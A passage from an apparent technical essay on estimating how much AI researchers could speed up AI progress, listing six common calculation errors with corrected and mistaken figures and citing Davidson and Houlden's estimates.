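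Davidson and Houlden start from speed-ups of 2x to 32x and estimate a 60% chance that AI makes more than three years of ordinary overall progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it makes more than ten. Both figures assume that compute stops growing.

### A checklist of errors

The table shows how six common mistakes would change the middle case. The correct figure differs in the last two rows because those examples need slightly different assumptions.

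| Error | Correct | With the error |
|---|---|---|
| Counting continuous work twice | 18x | 25x |
| Using token speed for task speed | 18x | 24x |
| Comparing with the median in one step and the best in another | 18x | 6.8x |
| Applying λ to speed | 18x | 6.3x |
| Applying a compute limit that λ already contains | 26x | 18x |
| Giving the same chips to researchers and experiments | 16x | 18x |

One way to check the estimate is to work out how long a familiar job would take. If an AI researcher is 50 times as fast as a person, and that figure already counts working through the night, it takes 3.4 hours to do what a person does in a calendar week. An estimate that implies 67 minutes has applied the factor of 3 for working hours twice.

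**Token speed.** The table gives the error as a factor of 2.5 because the token speed of OpenAI's Ultrafast service could overstate its gain on office tasks by that much. A sign of this error is that, in the estimate, every task speeds up by exactly the same factor as text generation, even tasks that are mostly waiting for programs to run.

**Median and best.** The AI researchers' taste gain should be above 1 even though they only match the best human, because the baseline is the pace of the whole human staff, most of whom are far below the best. Writing each ratio out in full, as "AI ÷ best human" or "best human ÷ median", makes a missing step easy to see.

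Strictly, the baseline should be the staff's average taste, not the median. If taste follows a lognormal distribution and the best person in a thousand has four times the median taste, the average is about 11% above the median. The taste gain then falls from 4 to 3.6, and the result falls from 18x to 17x.

Making the same 4,000 researchers 50 times as fast should raise serial-equivalent labour 50-fold, whatever λ is. If it rises only 3.2-fold, the estimate has applied a λ of 0.3 to speed.

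Davidson and Houlden apply λ only to the number of copies when they calculate their 15x starting speed-up, but to the whole research input in their equation for later progress. They do the latter because they convert later improvements into an equivalent number of copies. Anyone who used that equation to calculate a starting speed-up would get too low a number. For Davidson and Houlden's starting workforce, it would give 7.7x instead of 15x.

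Some estimates of λ already include a compute limit. The AI Futures Project post's λ of 0.3 covers only overlap between researchers, while Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.3 also includes the shortage of experiments. Using Davidson and Houlden's 0.3 in place of their actual λ of 0.6, and then limiting experiments again, counts the shortage twice and lowers the result from 26x to 18x. An estimate of λ includes the shortage if it assumes more researchers with the same chips, rather than with as many chips as they need.

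The shares of chips used for researchers, experiments and training should add up to no more than 100%. If the company takes a fifth of its experiment chips to run 200,000 AI researchers, the correct result is 16x. If it takes half, it can run 500,000 researchers, but progress falls to 12x because too few chips are left for experiments.
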